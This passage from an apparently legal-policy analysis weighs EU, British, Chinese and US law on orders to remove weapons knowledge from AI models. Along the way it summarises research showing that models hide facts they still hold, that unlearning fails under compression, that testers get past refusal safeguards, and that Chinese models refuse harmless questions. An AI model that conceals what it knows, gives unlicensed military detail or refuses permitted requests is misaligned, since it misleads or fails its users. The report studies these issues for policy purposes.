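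The code lists data filtering only as an example of a safety measure, alongside monitoring what users ask, training the model to refuse certain requests, and releasing it in stages to vetted users. Its example of filtering concerns data that might teach a model undesirable tendencies, such as written reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its answer, rather than data about weapons. A developer may therefore leave every virology paper in its training data if its other safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

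That freedom is narrower for a developer that publishes its weights. The code requires safeguards to withstand attempts to defeat them, including by further training. Refusals and output filters don't meet this requirement once the weights are public, so filtering the training data may be the only remaining measure that offers much resistance. O'Brien and colleagues' results would be useful evidence that it does. The code doesn't require open-weight developers to filter, but one that didn't would have trouble explaining what it had done instead to meet the requirement.

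The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission may also require the developer to take measures to reduce the risk, and it may restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers are the closest European law comes to Order C. The Commission could presumably specify unlearning as the measure, though the Act does not mention it. The Commission would have to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects expression and provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint", and a developer could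 ask the EU's courts to review the decision. For a model that runs only on the company's servers, the developer could argue that better refusal safeguards would reduce the risk with less damage. The Commission would have a stronger case against a model with public weights, but a recall would not retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

### Britain's offence of having useful information

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its criminal law goes further than American law in treating information itself as dangerous. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. In 2019 Parliament extended the offence to viewing such material online and raised the maximum sentence to 15 years. Prosecutors need not prove a terrorist purpose. By contrast,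 the American ban on teaching bomb-making depends on what the teacher intends or knows, and does not cover the pupil.

In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, limited section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 to information that by its nature calls for an explanation, such as a bomb manual. Read literally, the section would also cover a railway timetable. The accused must also know what kind of information he has. G, a prisoner with a serious mental illness, had collected material on explosives and said he did so to provoke the prison staff. The judges held that this was not a "reasonable excuse", the main defence. If the accused offers evidence of such an excuse, the prosecution must disprove it. Since 2019 the Act has specified that reasonable excuses include academic research, journalism, and having no reason to believe that a document contained information covered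 by the section.

The other defendant in *R v G* complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected his case in 2011. The court found the offence proportionate partly because the defence was available. An American court would probably have struck down such a law or read into it a requirement of criminal purpose, so the case shows how much more restriction Article 10 permits than American law does.

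The offence could apply to both users and developers of AI. A user who asks a chatbot for bomb-making instructions and saves the answer has made a record of them. The developer's training data is also a record, and a very large web collection may well contain a few bomb-making manuals. A developer that has never looked for them can say it did not know they were there, but one that finds them with a filter and keeps them for safety research would have to rely on its reasons for keeping them. A prosecution seems very unlikely, but a British removal law ought to protect people who compile lists of dangerous documents in order to remove them.

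It is doubtful whether the weights themselves are a record. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), an English judge held that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy of the pictures used in training, because the model did not store them. The Munich court that found song lyrics inside OpenAI's models took the opposite view a week later. Both were copyright cases, and the English ruling depended on the wording of a statute. Still, a prosecutor would need the German court's reasoning to argue that a company possessed a bomb manual because its model could recite one.

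### Nuclear information and defence notices

Britain restricts nuclear information through several narrower offences, not through a general rule that it is secret from the moment it is created. Section 11 of the Atomic Energy Act 1946 makes it an offence to communicate information about atomic energy plants and how they work without a minister's consent. The minister cannot refuse consent if the information is unimportant for defence, and people may repeat information that has lawfully become public. The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 made it an offence to disclose information that might prejudice the security of nuclear sites or material, if the person intends that result or is reckless about it. It also lets ministers prohibit disclosures about uranium enrichment.

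These laws restrict disclosure, so they fit a model's answers better than its training. The 1946 Act's exception for public information would protect a developer whose model repeats a published textbook, but it might not protect one whose model works out an unpublished detail of a plant. Recklessness is the more worrying standard for a developer, because a company that does nothing after a credible warning about its model may be reckless even if it intends no harm.

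Britain mostly relies on advice to limit what the press publishes. The Defence and Security Media Advisory Committee, which includes officials and media representatives, issues standing notices asking editors to seek advice before publishing certain details, such as those of nuclear weapons. The notices have no legal force. They work partly because journalists help to run the system, and partly because the government can still prosecute or seek an injunction, as it did over *Spycatcher*.

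A minister could make a similar request to AI developers without any new law. The US government made such a request to the two journals when it sent them the NSABB's recommendations. If the request came with threats, a developer could argue that it was a restriction, as the paperback publishers did in *Bantam Books*. The argument would be especially strong under Article 10, because a restriction with no legal basis fails before a court considers whether it was necessary.

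### The protection for research in British export law

Section 8 of the Export Control Act 2002 is the clearest British safeguard for scientific knowledge. It bars ministers from making an export control order that restricts any of the following, unless the interference is necessary and goes no further than necessary:

- communicating information in the ordinary course of scientific research
- making information generally available to the public
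- communicating information that is already generally available to the public.

Unlike the EU exemptions, section 8 explicitly protects the act of publishing. As the Haarlem court read the EU rules, Fouchier could not use the public-domain exemption to publish his findings, because they were not yet public. Under section 8, a minister who wanted to require a licence to publish a paper like his would have to justify the restriction on publication itself.

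Section 8 gives only limited protection, though, because the minister decides whether the interference is necessary, based on the circumstances when he makes the order. It also limits only orders under that Act, and Britain kept the EU's dual-use regulation in its own law after leaving the Union, so a British virologist could still face the Dutch argument. Section 8 would help an AI developer whose model repeats published science to users abroad, but it would not apply to a domestic law about what a model may contain.

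British judges could not strike down an Act of Parliament that ordered AI developers to remove knowledge from their models. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, they would try to read the Act in a way that fits Article 10. If they could not, the higher courts could declare it incompatible, but it would stay in force until Parliament changed it. Courts could usually quash a minister's order made under a broader statute if the order breached Article 10. It therefore matters even more in Britain than in the United States whether the statute itself defines the knowledge to be removed or leaves that to a minister. If the statute defines it, a developer's best remaining hope would be a complaint to the European Court of Human Rights, which would take years.

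## China's rules on training data and model correction

A company in China that wants to offer a chatbot to the public has to screen its training data, test the model's answers against an official list of risks, and usually file the results with a regulator. If unlawful output appears later, the company has to correct the model. Most of these rules concern political speech, and weapons knowledge comes up mainly in separate guidance.

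### The 2023 Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in 2023. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies or universities that develop a model without offering it to the public, so they may keep a model that they could not lawfully launch.

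Article 4 bans, among other things, incitement to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, content that endangers national security or harms the nation's image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information". Article 9 makes the provider responsible for output as the producer of online content, but does not give it a speaker's rights. American courts have not decided whether a model's answers are the developer's speech.

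Article 7 requires developers to use training data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, obtain consent to use personal information unless another law excuses them, and work to make the data more accurate, objective and diverse. The article sets no threshold for how much banned content makes a source unusable, but the technical standards do.

Article 14 comes closest to a removal order. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, take it down, correct the problem through measures such as "model optimization training", and report to the authorities. An April 2023 draft would have given providers three months to stop the content from recurring, but the final text sets no fixed deadline and does not require a particular method. A Chinese provider could apparently comply by training its model to refuse, whereas Order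 C, the letter to one company, rules out refusal safeguards.

Services that can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Inspectors may ask where training data came from and how staff labelled it, and regulators may suspend a service that refuses to make corrections. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, describes a CAC campaign from April to July 2025, after which the regulator reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict rules for collecting web pages.

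### What developers have to measure

Two documents contain the detailed rules. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China followed with a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025, and kept the main numbers from the 2024 document. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei helped draft both, and DeepSeek helped draft the second.

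Both documents list 31 risks, ranging from subversion to age discrimination and stolen trade secrets. Content that involves any of the first 29 counts as "illegal and unhealthy information".

| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random sample, no set size | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% clean |
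| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% clean |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

Developers also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which they update weekly and use to filter the data and check answers. The questions in the last row of the table test whether a model is too cautious. They must cover China's political system, history, culture and heroic martyrs, so a model cannot pass by declining to discuss China.

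The test of risky questions applies to the model's own output, before any outside filter changes it, which is stricter than testing the finished product. But refusals that the developer has trained into the model still help the model pass, and Order B, the licence for AI models, would switch those off.

China's pass thresholds for training data are better suited to censorship than to keeping weapons knowledge out of a model. A developer must filter all its data, but a collection of a billion documents would pass the software check with up to 20 million bad ones left in it. Papers that would help someone build a biological weapon make up a tiny share of any large collection, so a developer could keep every one of them and still pass. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, discarded every document its strict filter flagged.

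The 2024 document also barred developers from training on any information that China blocks under its internet laws. The 2025 standard has no such clause, and it moves many of the numbers into an appendix of reference methods. It mentions "machine unlearning" only as a way to remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

The 2025 standard is formally only recommended, but officials use it when they review filings. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated it, finds it unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely. A companion standard covers training data. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of the draft, explains that "safety" in the standard includes censoring criticism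 of Communist Party rule. China issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET had not found the full text publicly available when it published its translation.

In 2026 these rules were still in place, and China had no general AI law. On November 4, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that the government would speed up work on such a law. Scholars have written several model laws, including one from a group at Nanjing University, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, which supplies some of the penalties for breaking the Interim Measures, effective January 1, 2026.

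### Weapons knowledge

None of the 31 risks is about instructions for making weapons. The list includes the promotion of terrorism and "other content prohibited by laws", but a developer could meet every numerical requirement in the table without asking its model about nerve agents. The 2024 document advised developers to watch for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but included no test for these uses.

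China's safety frameworks go further. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (September 2024) tells developers to keep sensitive material about missiles and nuclear, biological or chemical weapons out of their training data, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024). The second version, from September 2025, keeps this measure and explains the danger at more length. It warns that training data may include basic knowledge about such weapons and that some models can also look up material, which together could help terrorists "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" them (quoted in China Daily). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge. TC260 released a third version in September 2026, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

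The instruction to exclude weapons data has the same aim as Order A, the rule on training data, but the frameworks are guidance, with no list of documents, sampling test or penalty. Their term "sensitive data" could mean a classified design or a virology textbook. Moonshot said it made its cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro because of its own worries about releasing an open model.

### What a developer can challenge

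Article 35 of China's constitution guarantees citizens freedom of speech and of the press, while Article 51 forbids them to use their freedoms to harm the interests of the state or society. A developer would gain little from arguing about either article, because Chinese courts cannot strike down a law for breaching the constitution. The legislature's Standing Committee has the power to interpret the constitution. In 2001, the Supreme People's Court tried to apply the constitution directly, relying on the right to education in the case of Qi Yuling, whose college place another woman had taken by using her name. The court withdrew that interpretation in 2008.

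A company can sue over a particular decision, such as a fine or a suspension, under the Administrative Litigation Law. It could argue that the agency lacked evidence, exceeded its powers or imposed a plainly unfair penalty. It could not ask the court to annul the Interim Measures, because the law lets judges examine some of the lower-ranking documents behind a decision but not ministry rules such as the Measures. The company could only write to the State Council, China's cabinet, and suggest that it review the Measures. It would also hesitate to sue a regulator with which it must file its next service.

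Chinese courts play a larger role when an AI system harms someone. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes a Supreme People's Court Opinion under which providers of generative AI services are liable only if they were at fault. This rule helps a developer defend against a claim by an injured user, but not against an order to change its model.

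### Effects on Chinese models

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused less than 3% of the time. Some answers were worse than refusals, such as one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

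The gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology or general caution probably does not explain it. ChatGLM, which refused least, was also the only Chinese model released before the Interim Measures took effect. This fits with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM also had academic origins, and Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove the cause.

Other studies suggest that the effects are uneven and mostly limited to politics. *R1dacted* (2025) tested 10,030 sensitive prompts on Alibaba's QwQ-32B and counted only 13 clear refusals, but found strong censorship in DeepSeek's R1. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused under 3% of a broad set of prompts, mainly on sensitive Chinese topics. Models still sometimes refuse harmless requests by mistake. For example, DeepSeek refused to give Pan and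 Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because a rock inscription nearby praises Mao.

The evidence so far suggests that Chinese models mostly contain politically sensitive knowledge but leave it out of their answers. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 to comment on 646 topics that Chinese censors had suppressed. It returned an error or a blank on 12. On another 72, its written reasoning mentioned the topic but its final answer did not. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers searched for words from their own prompt, and a model can repeat a name without containing any information about the person.

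The evidence from Alibaba's Qwen3 models is better. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) checked the models' answers against more than 1,500 facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave correct ones. Further training on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects made them more truthful, which could hardly have happened if the facts were missing. No technique removed every false answer. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found similar evidence by comparing an earlier Qwen model before and after post-training. The two versions processed ordinary prompts alike but diverged sharply on sensitive Chinese ones, as one would expect if the developer had added the sensitivity after the model had learned the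 facts.

Some knowledge may really be absent from the models. Pan and Xu point out that decades of online censorship have left little Chinese-language text about protests for a model to learn from. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that some apparent refusals occurred because the model did not know the politician it was asked about.

### How well the system works and how far it spreads

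Supporters of removal orders can fairly cite China as proof that a government can make developers screen very large text collections without destroying its AI industry. Hundreds of services have gone through the process, and Chinese companies still make the best open-weight models. Pass marks are also easier to meet than a demand to remove certain knowledge completely, and China's rules limit refusals of lawful questions, a safeguard that Order B lacks.

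China has shown that it can make models suppress answers, but an order to remove weapons knowledge would have to do more. Political censorship succeeds if most people who ask about Tiananmen get nothing useful, so a refusal rate of 95% is good enough. An order to keep pathogen methods from terrorists has to stop even the rare user who keeps trying, and Casademunt and colleagues recovered facts that developers had trained their models to hide. Only China's rules on weapons data would aim to keep the knowledge out of models entirely, and those rules include no test for whether it is absent.

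China's keyword lists, classifiers and question banks would work the same way for nerve agents as for Tiananmen, and officials can add a subject by changing the list. China was censoring the internet long before it had chatbots, so its history is not evidence that a rule on weapons leads to a rule on politics. In other countries, the risk of that expansion depends on who controls the list and whether a court can review what goes on it.

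The effects also reach users abroad, because foreign companies build products on Chinese open models, and users may not know that those models avoid certain subjects. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that R1's censorship carries over to models trained on its answers. It may carry over only in part, since Casademunt and colleagues found that one such model, built on Meta's Llama, made far fewer false statements than R1 itself. Models from developers outside China's reach may also be affected. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, GPT-4o and Claude Opus were friendlier to Beijing when researchers questioned them in Chinese than in English. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic files its models with the CAC, so the likely source is Chinese-language training text that censors had already shaped.

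## Three removal orders tested against US law

An American developer that received a removal order could ask a judge to strike it down, which a Chinese developer can't do. The result would depend partly on whether the First Amendment covers AI models at all, a question no appeals court has settled.

### Three views of what a model is

A court could decide that a model is not speech, in which case the government would need only a rational basis for an order. It could treat a model as a tool for speech, like a loudspeaker, and apply intermediate scrutiny. Or it could protect a model fully and apply strict scrutiny to any order based on content.

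*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024) takes a middle view. It defends SB 1047, a California bill that would have stopped developers from releasing a model that could easily help someone cause mass casualties. The governor later vetoed the bill. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the training code that engineers write and discuss, and a model's answers when a person uses the model to express something, but probably not the weights. At the other end, *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026), written for TechFreedom, argues that both the public's right to receive information and the developer's editorial choices protect a model's answers. An essay in Lawfare finds that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech".

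Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. Mark and Scher give lawmakers similar advice. This is good advice because a deadline and a route to court place little burden on the government, and a licensing system without them could be struck down in the first lawsuit.

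The table shows the more likely result for each sample order, assuming that Congress has authorized Orders A and B and taking Order C as written.

| | Not speech | Tool for speech | Fully protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Order A** (filter listed data) | Survives | A short, reviewed list may survive; a long one fails | Probably fails |
| **Order B** (pass a test before release) | Survives if the pass mark is achievable | Survives if Congress adds deadlines, court review and a fairer pass mark | Fails as written; a narrower version has some chance |
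| **Order C** (letter to one company) | Fails for lack of authority | Fails for lack of authority | Fails on authority and on speech |

### Order A and the choice of documents

The government's best argument for Order A is that it restricts nobody's speech, since the listed documents stay in print and training communicates nothing to anyone. The developer's best reply is that choosing what a model learns is editing. Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, made this point during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, as Reason (2026) reported. She wrote that developers decide what kind of information to train on, how much of it and which sources to trust, and that those decisions shape the model's answers. A developer could strengthen this argument by deliberately keeping the virology literature and recording why.

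If a court accepts that reply, the government will have great difficulty denying that the order is content-based, since the Secretary of Commerce must read a document to decide whether to list it. Order A is weakest on this point because it singles out lawful documents for what they contain. The government could answer that the list takes no side in any debate, and cite Justice Kagan's suggestion in *Chiles* that content-based laws of that kind might deserve a milder test. It could also cite the TikTok ruling, which The Nation (2025) called very good news for AI regulation. But the TikTok law was aimed at data collection, while the Secretary would be worried only about what the documents say.

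The government has a stronger position on prior restraint, because Order A doesn't stop any document from being published and lets the developer release any model trained on the filtered data. The case would therefore probably depend on fit.

An order doesn't have to fit its purpose perfectly to survive strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher point to *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), in which the Supreme Court applied that test and still upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for donations. The Court wrote that a rule must be "narrowly tailored", not "perfectly tailored". The Secretary could defend a list with some mistakes, but not if most of its entries were mistakes.

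### A list of 10,000 virology papers

An invented example shows how easily a list could end up with mostly harmless papers. Suppose the scientific literature contains 850,000 virology papers that would give an attacker no practical help and 1,500 that would. Officials screen them all with a very good program, which catches all 1,500 and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. But 1% of 850,000 is 8,500, so most of the 10,000 papers on the list are harmless.

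Suppose also that 1,200 of the 1,500 helpful papers are useful in ordinary medicine, such as designing vaccines, and that libraries or public websites hold all but 100 of the papers on the list.

| Papers on the list | Number | Useful in ordinary medicine | Available elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practical help to an attacker | 8,500 | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| Help attackers and doctors | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,150 |
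| Help attackers, little medical use | 300 | 0 | 250 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,700 | 9,900 |

In this example, 97% of the listed papers serve ordinary medicine, and an attacker could still read 99% of them through a library. A developer would emphasize both figures in its brief. A program ten times as accurate would wrongly flag 850 papers. The list would shrink to 2,350, but 87% of those would still serve ordinary medicine.

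The Secretary could have people check the list. Ten reviewers spending 20 minutes on each paper could read all 10,000 in about two months, so a court would ask why nobody had done it. Reviewers could take the 8,500 harmless papers off the list fairly easily. They would argue over the other 1,500, as the US biosecurity board did when it split 12 to 6 over a single bird flu paper.

The Secretary might then list only the 300 papers with little medical use. Doctors would lose almost nothing, but the model could still learn from the other 1,200, so the order would remove only a fifth of the papers that would help an attacker. Narrowing the list to spare doctors therefore weakens its fit with the goal of stopping attackers. The Secretary could defend the shorter list by showing that the 300 papers matter more than their number suggests, perhaps because they contain steps that appear nowhere else.

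The library figure weakens the government's case less than it seems to, because a model can find the relevant papers, explain them and answer follow-up questions, which a shelf of journals can't do. But the government would have to prove that this makes a difference. It could train the same model with and without the listed papers and measure how much more the first version helps a novice. If it found a large difference, a short list might well survive intermediate scrutiny. Without such a test, the government would be relying on the deference the Supreme Court showed in *Holder*, a case about advice to terrorist groups in which the speakers could still publish the same lessons for everyone.

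### Order B and the licence to release

Order B forbids the release of a large model until the Center for AI Standards and Innovation certifies that it does no better than a reference model that never learned the listed knowledge. The government would say that the Center tests what a product can do, as aviation regulators test an aircraft before it carries passengers. Salib and colleagues compare such a requirement to a ban on outdoor fires during a drought, which the state may impose even though it temporarily prevents protesters from burning effigies. In their view, a safety test is not unconstitutional merely because some models will fail it and not be released.

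The developer would reply that the Center can't run the test without reading the model's answers and judging them by subject. Mark and Scher partly agree. They think that stopping a model from giving bioweapon instructions is closer to regulating conduct than to censorship, but accept that the instructions would still be speech and that a court might well apply strict scrutiny.

Order B is also harsher than SB 1047, the bill that Salib and colleagues were defending. SB 1047 let developers either certify that they had reasonably excluded the dangerous capability or keep it and take precautions against misuse. Order B allows only exclusion, so a developer that kept the capability would fail even with excellent safeguards. Salib and colleagues' article predates *Chiles*, which weakened one of their fallback arguments, that such output would almost certainly count as speech integral to crime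 or as help for terrorists.

They think a safety law would fail even a lenient test if regulators rejected safety certificates unread or deliberately set an impossibly high standard. Order B's pass mark has a similar flaw, though not by design. Suppose the Center asks 1,000 questions with four options each, and the developer's model knows no more than the reference model. Both will score about 25% by guessing, and luck alone will put the developer's model ahead nearly half the time, which would fail it under the order as written. Allowing a margin of about 3.2 percentage points would cut these false failures to one in twenty. Even then, a model tested separately on the four listed subjects would have a 19% chance of failing at least one while knowing nothing about any of them. The order would need a wider margin, or a right for the developer to retake the test with fresh questions.

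Order B's main legal weakness is its procedure. Mark and Scher treat a licence for releasing models as an "administrative prior restraint", which needs clear standards and the *Freedman* safeguards. Order B has a fairly clear standard but none of the safeguards. Congress could fix this by giving the Center 30 days to either grant the certificate or go to court, where it would have to prove its case.

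The secret test questions would remain a problem. The Cato Institute's Juan Londoño has criticized the current voluntary framework because only the evaluated companies, if anyone, know what officials test and nobody publishes the results (Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño*). Secrecy would do more harm under a compulsory licence, because a developer that can't see the questions can't show that the Center marked an answer wrongly. A judge could examine them in private, with lawyers and experts who hold security clearances. This would be slow and awkward, but courts already handle classified evidence similarly.

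By Mark and Scher's count, a major new rule can need 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days or more of public comment, and another 90 days of review. Getting approval to collect information from companies can take more than 200 days. They want Congress to exempt AI regulators from much of this process so that the rules don't lag behind the models. An exemption would make the list of forbidden knowledge easier to update, but the government would lose the public record that would best persuade a judge that the list was reasonable.

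As written, Order B probably loses unless a court holds that models are not speech. With the repairs, it would be the easiest of the three orders to defend under intermediate scrutiny.

### Order C and the letter to one company

Order C requires one company to remove its model's knowledge of a named pathogen within 14 days or suspend access to the model. Before considering free speech, a judge would ask what law authorizes the order. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to settle a question of great economic or political importance, a rule known as the major questions doctrine. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading.

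The government's best answer is that a letter about one pathogen in one model is a small matter. But a judge would probably look at the size of the power rather than its first use, since an agency that can order changes to one model can order them for every model. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency may restrict frontier models in general. They consider the Defense Production Act a poor fit because it helps the president secure supplies, not keep products off the market. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June letter to Anthropic also discusses a 2019 executive order on foreign threats to American communications technology, but that order targets imports.

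The Commerce Department could instead require an export licence, as it did in June, and refuse to grant one until the company changed its model. Londoño (2026) warns in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits. A company under that pressure might comply without going to court.

If the case reached court, the company would also argue that it had a right to be heard. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges decide how much process is due by weighing the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's interest. The government would rely on the exception for emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let the city seize food it considered rotten without a hearing first, because the owner could sue afterwards. Mark and Scher think a court would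 extend this reasoning to an imminent danger from a model. However, Order C offers no hearing afterwards either, and its 14-day deadline for a new model undercuts the claim of urgency because it leaves time for a short hearing first.

The company might add that officials had singled it out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) made this complaint about the June letter and argued that rules on AI must be "rational and evenhanded". Mark and Scher doubt that an equal protection claim would succeed, since the government would need only a rational reason for treating one company differently. The complaint would do more to weaken the government's argument that the order fits its purpose, because users could get the same help from a rival's model.

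Under the First Amendment, Order C resembles an injunction issued without a judge. The government's best argument is that the order targets specific knowledge, and it would have evidence that this model gives detailed help. But the order would suppress output from a product already in use. If the First Amendment fully protects models, the government would have to meet something like Justice Stewart's test in the Pentagon Papers case and show that harm will surely and immediately follow. Evidence that the model is capable would not be enough, but evidence that a known group is using it to grow the pathogen might be.

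The letter also demands something the company may be unable to do, because compressing a model can undo unlearning. To run a model on cheaper computers, users often compress it to four bits per weight, which rounds each weight to one of 16 values. The paper *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail under this compression, probably because the small changes that hid the knowledge disappear in the rounding. Its own method did better, but the tests used only multiple-choice questions. Compression is therefore another way a company that met the deadline could end up in breach.

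If a statute supported its case, the government would do better to ask a judge for a temporary order requiring the company to block particular answers while both sides gather evidence. That would achieve most of Order C's purpose without requiring the company to change the model's weights within two weeks.

### Published lists, secret lists and the word "knowledge"

A published list of dangerous documents would guide attackers, but if the list is secret, a scientist whose paper is on it may never find out, and a developer can't argue that it is too long.

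Publishing a digital fingerprint of each document, a short code calculated from its text, would let developers search their data without being given the titles. Technology companies find known images of child abuse this way. But fingerprints would not keep the titles of published papers secret, because anyone with a large collection of virology papers could calculate their fingerprints and see which ones matched. Fingerprints of exact text would also miss the "close copies" that Order A covers.

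A badly made list would be the safest to publish because its harmless papers would hide the dangerous ones, but it would also be the worst for medicine. A better compromise would be to show the list only to cleared staff at each developer, tell authors when officials list their work, and let a judge review disputed entries in private. FIRE, the free speech group, has proposed a law requiring federal officials to disclose their communications with chatbot companies about moderating content (FIRE). A removal law could require similar disclosure after a delay.

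Defining "knowledge" is a separate difficulty. Order A avoids it by listing documents, and Order B by using a test score. Order C requires that the model no longer "hold" the knowledge, without explaining how anyone would check. A model might fail to answer a direct question yet work out the same method when asked for it in ten harmless steps. A company that can't tell whether it has complied has a strong claim that the order is too vague. Mark and Scher suggest borrowing definitions from the companies' own safety policies, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which describe the capabilities they treat as high risk. A developer would then find it hard to call the terms incomprehensible.

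### State orders, export rules and atomic secrets

States could also issue removal orders, and the First Amendment would bind them in the same way. A comment on Colorado's AI law warned that other states could pass opposite rules about what AI tools may generate (Cato Institute). If California ordered the removal of the 1,500 papers and Texas barred developers from withholding medical literature, one model could not lawfully serve both states.

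A company might object that no state should decide what knowledge everyone's model contains. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) weakened that objection. In that case, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states bore most of the cost. Congress could override state rules, but its 2025 attempt failed when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*.

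Some AI answers may already be illegal under US export law. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, published by Just Security, reports that the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers for information in several categories of military equipment, without using jailbreaks. Every model gave information in at least one category that probably required an export licence, though nobody built the items to check that the answers were correct. The article argues that the exemption for public information won't always apply, partly because an answer to one user is not a publication. In civil cases, the company may be liable even if the user tricked the model.

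The Atomic Energy Act may reach further, because it covers disclosures to Americans as well. If a model deduced an unpublished weapon design from textbooks, the answer could be "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it existed. A developer that meant no harm would commit a crime only if it had reason to believe that someone would misuse the data, but an official warning might give it that reason. The government could also ask a judge for an injunction, as it did against *The Progressive*. No court has applied the Act to a model's answer.

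These laws help the government less than they seem to. They restrict passing information to people, so a developer could comply by making its model refuse to share it. They also give the developer an argument against Order B's ban on nuclear weapon designs, since Congress has already chosen a narrower way to protect the same secrets.

### Less restrictive means

If strict scrutiny applies, the government must show that milder measures would not work as well. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court kept a federal law against online material harmful to children on hold, because the government had not shown that filtering software in the home would be less effective. A developer would present refusal safeguards as today's equivalent of those filters. They leave virologists with most of what they need, and a company can strengthen them in days. But Just Security cites research in which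 professional testers got past models' defences more than 70% of the time.

User checks would let developers reserve the full model for approved scientists. To defend a law requiring such checks, the government could cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornographic websites under intermediate scrutiny. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* argues that the ruling weakens AI companies' claims, mainly on child safety. The analogy is imperfect because Texas was keeping children from material they had no right to see, whereas adults have a right to read about viruses. Users can also lie about who and where they are.

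Monitoring suspicious requests would close part of the gap in the bomb-making law, but civil liberties groups dislike it too. FIRE argues that surveillance makes people choose between giving up the tool and risking a visit from the police. A court might still find that monitoring restricts speech less than removal does, even if thousands of researchers find it more intimidating.

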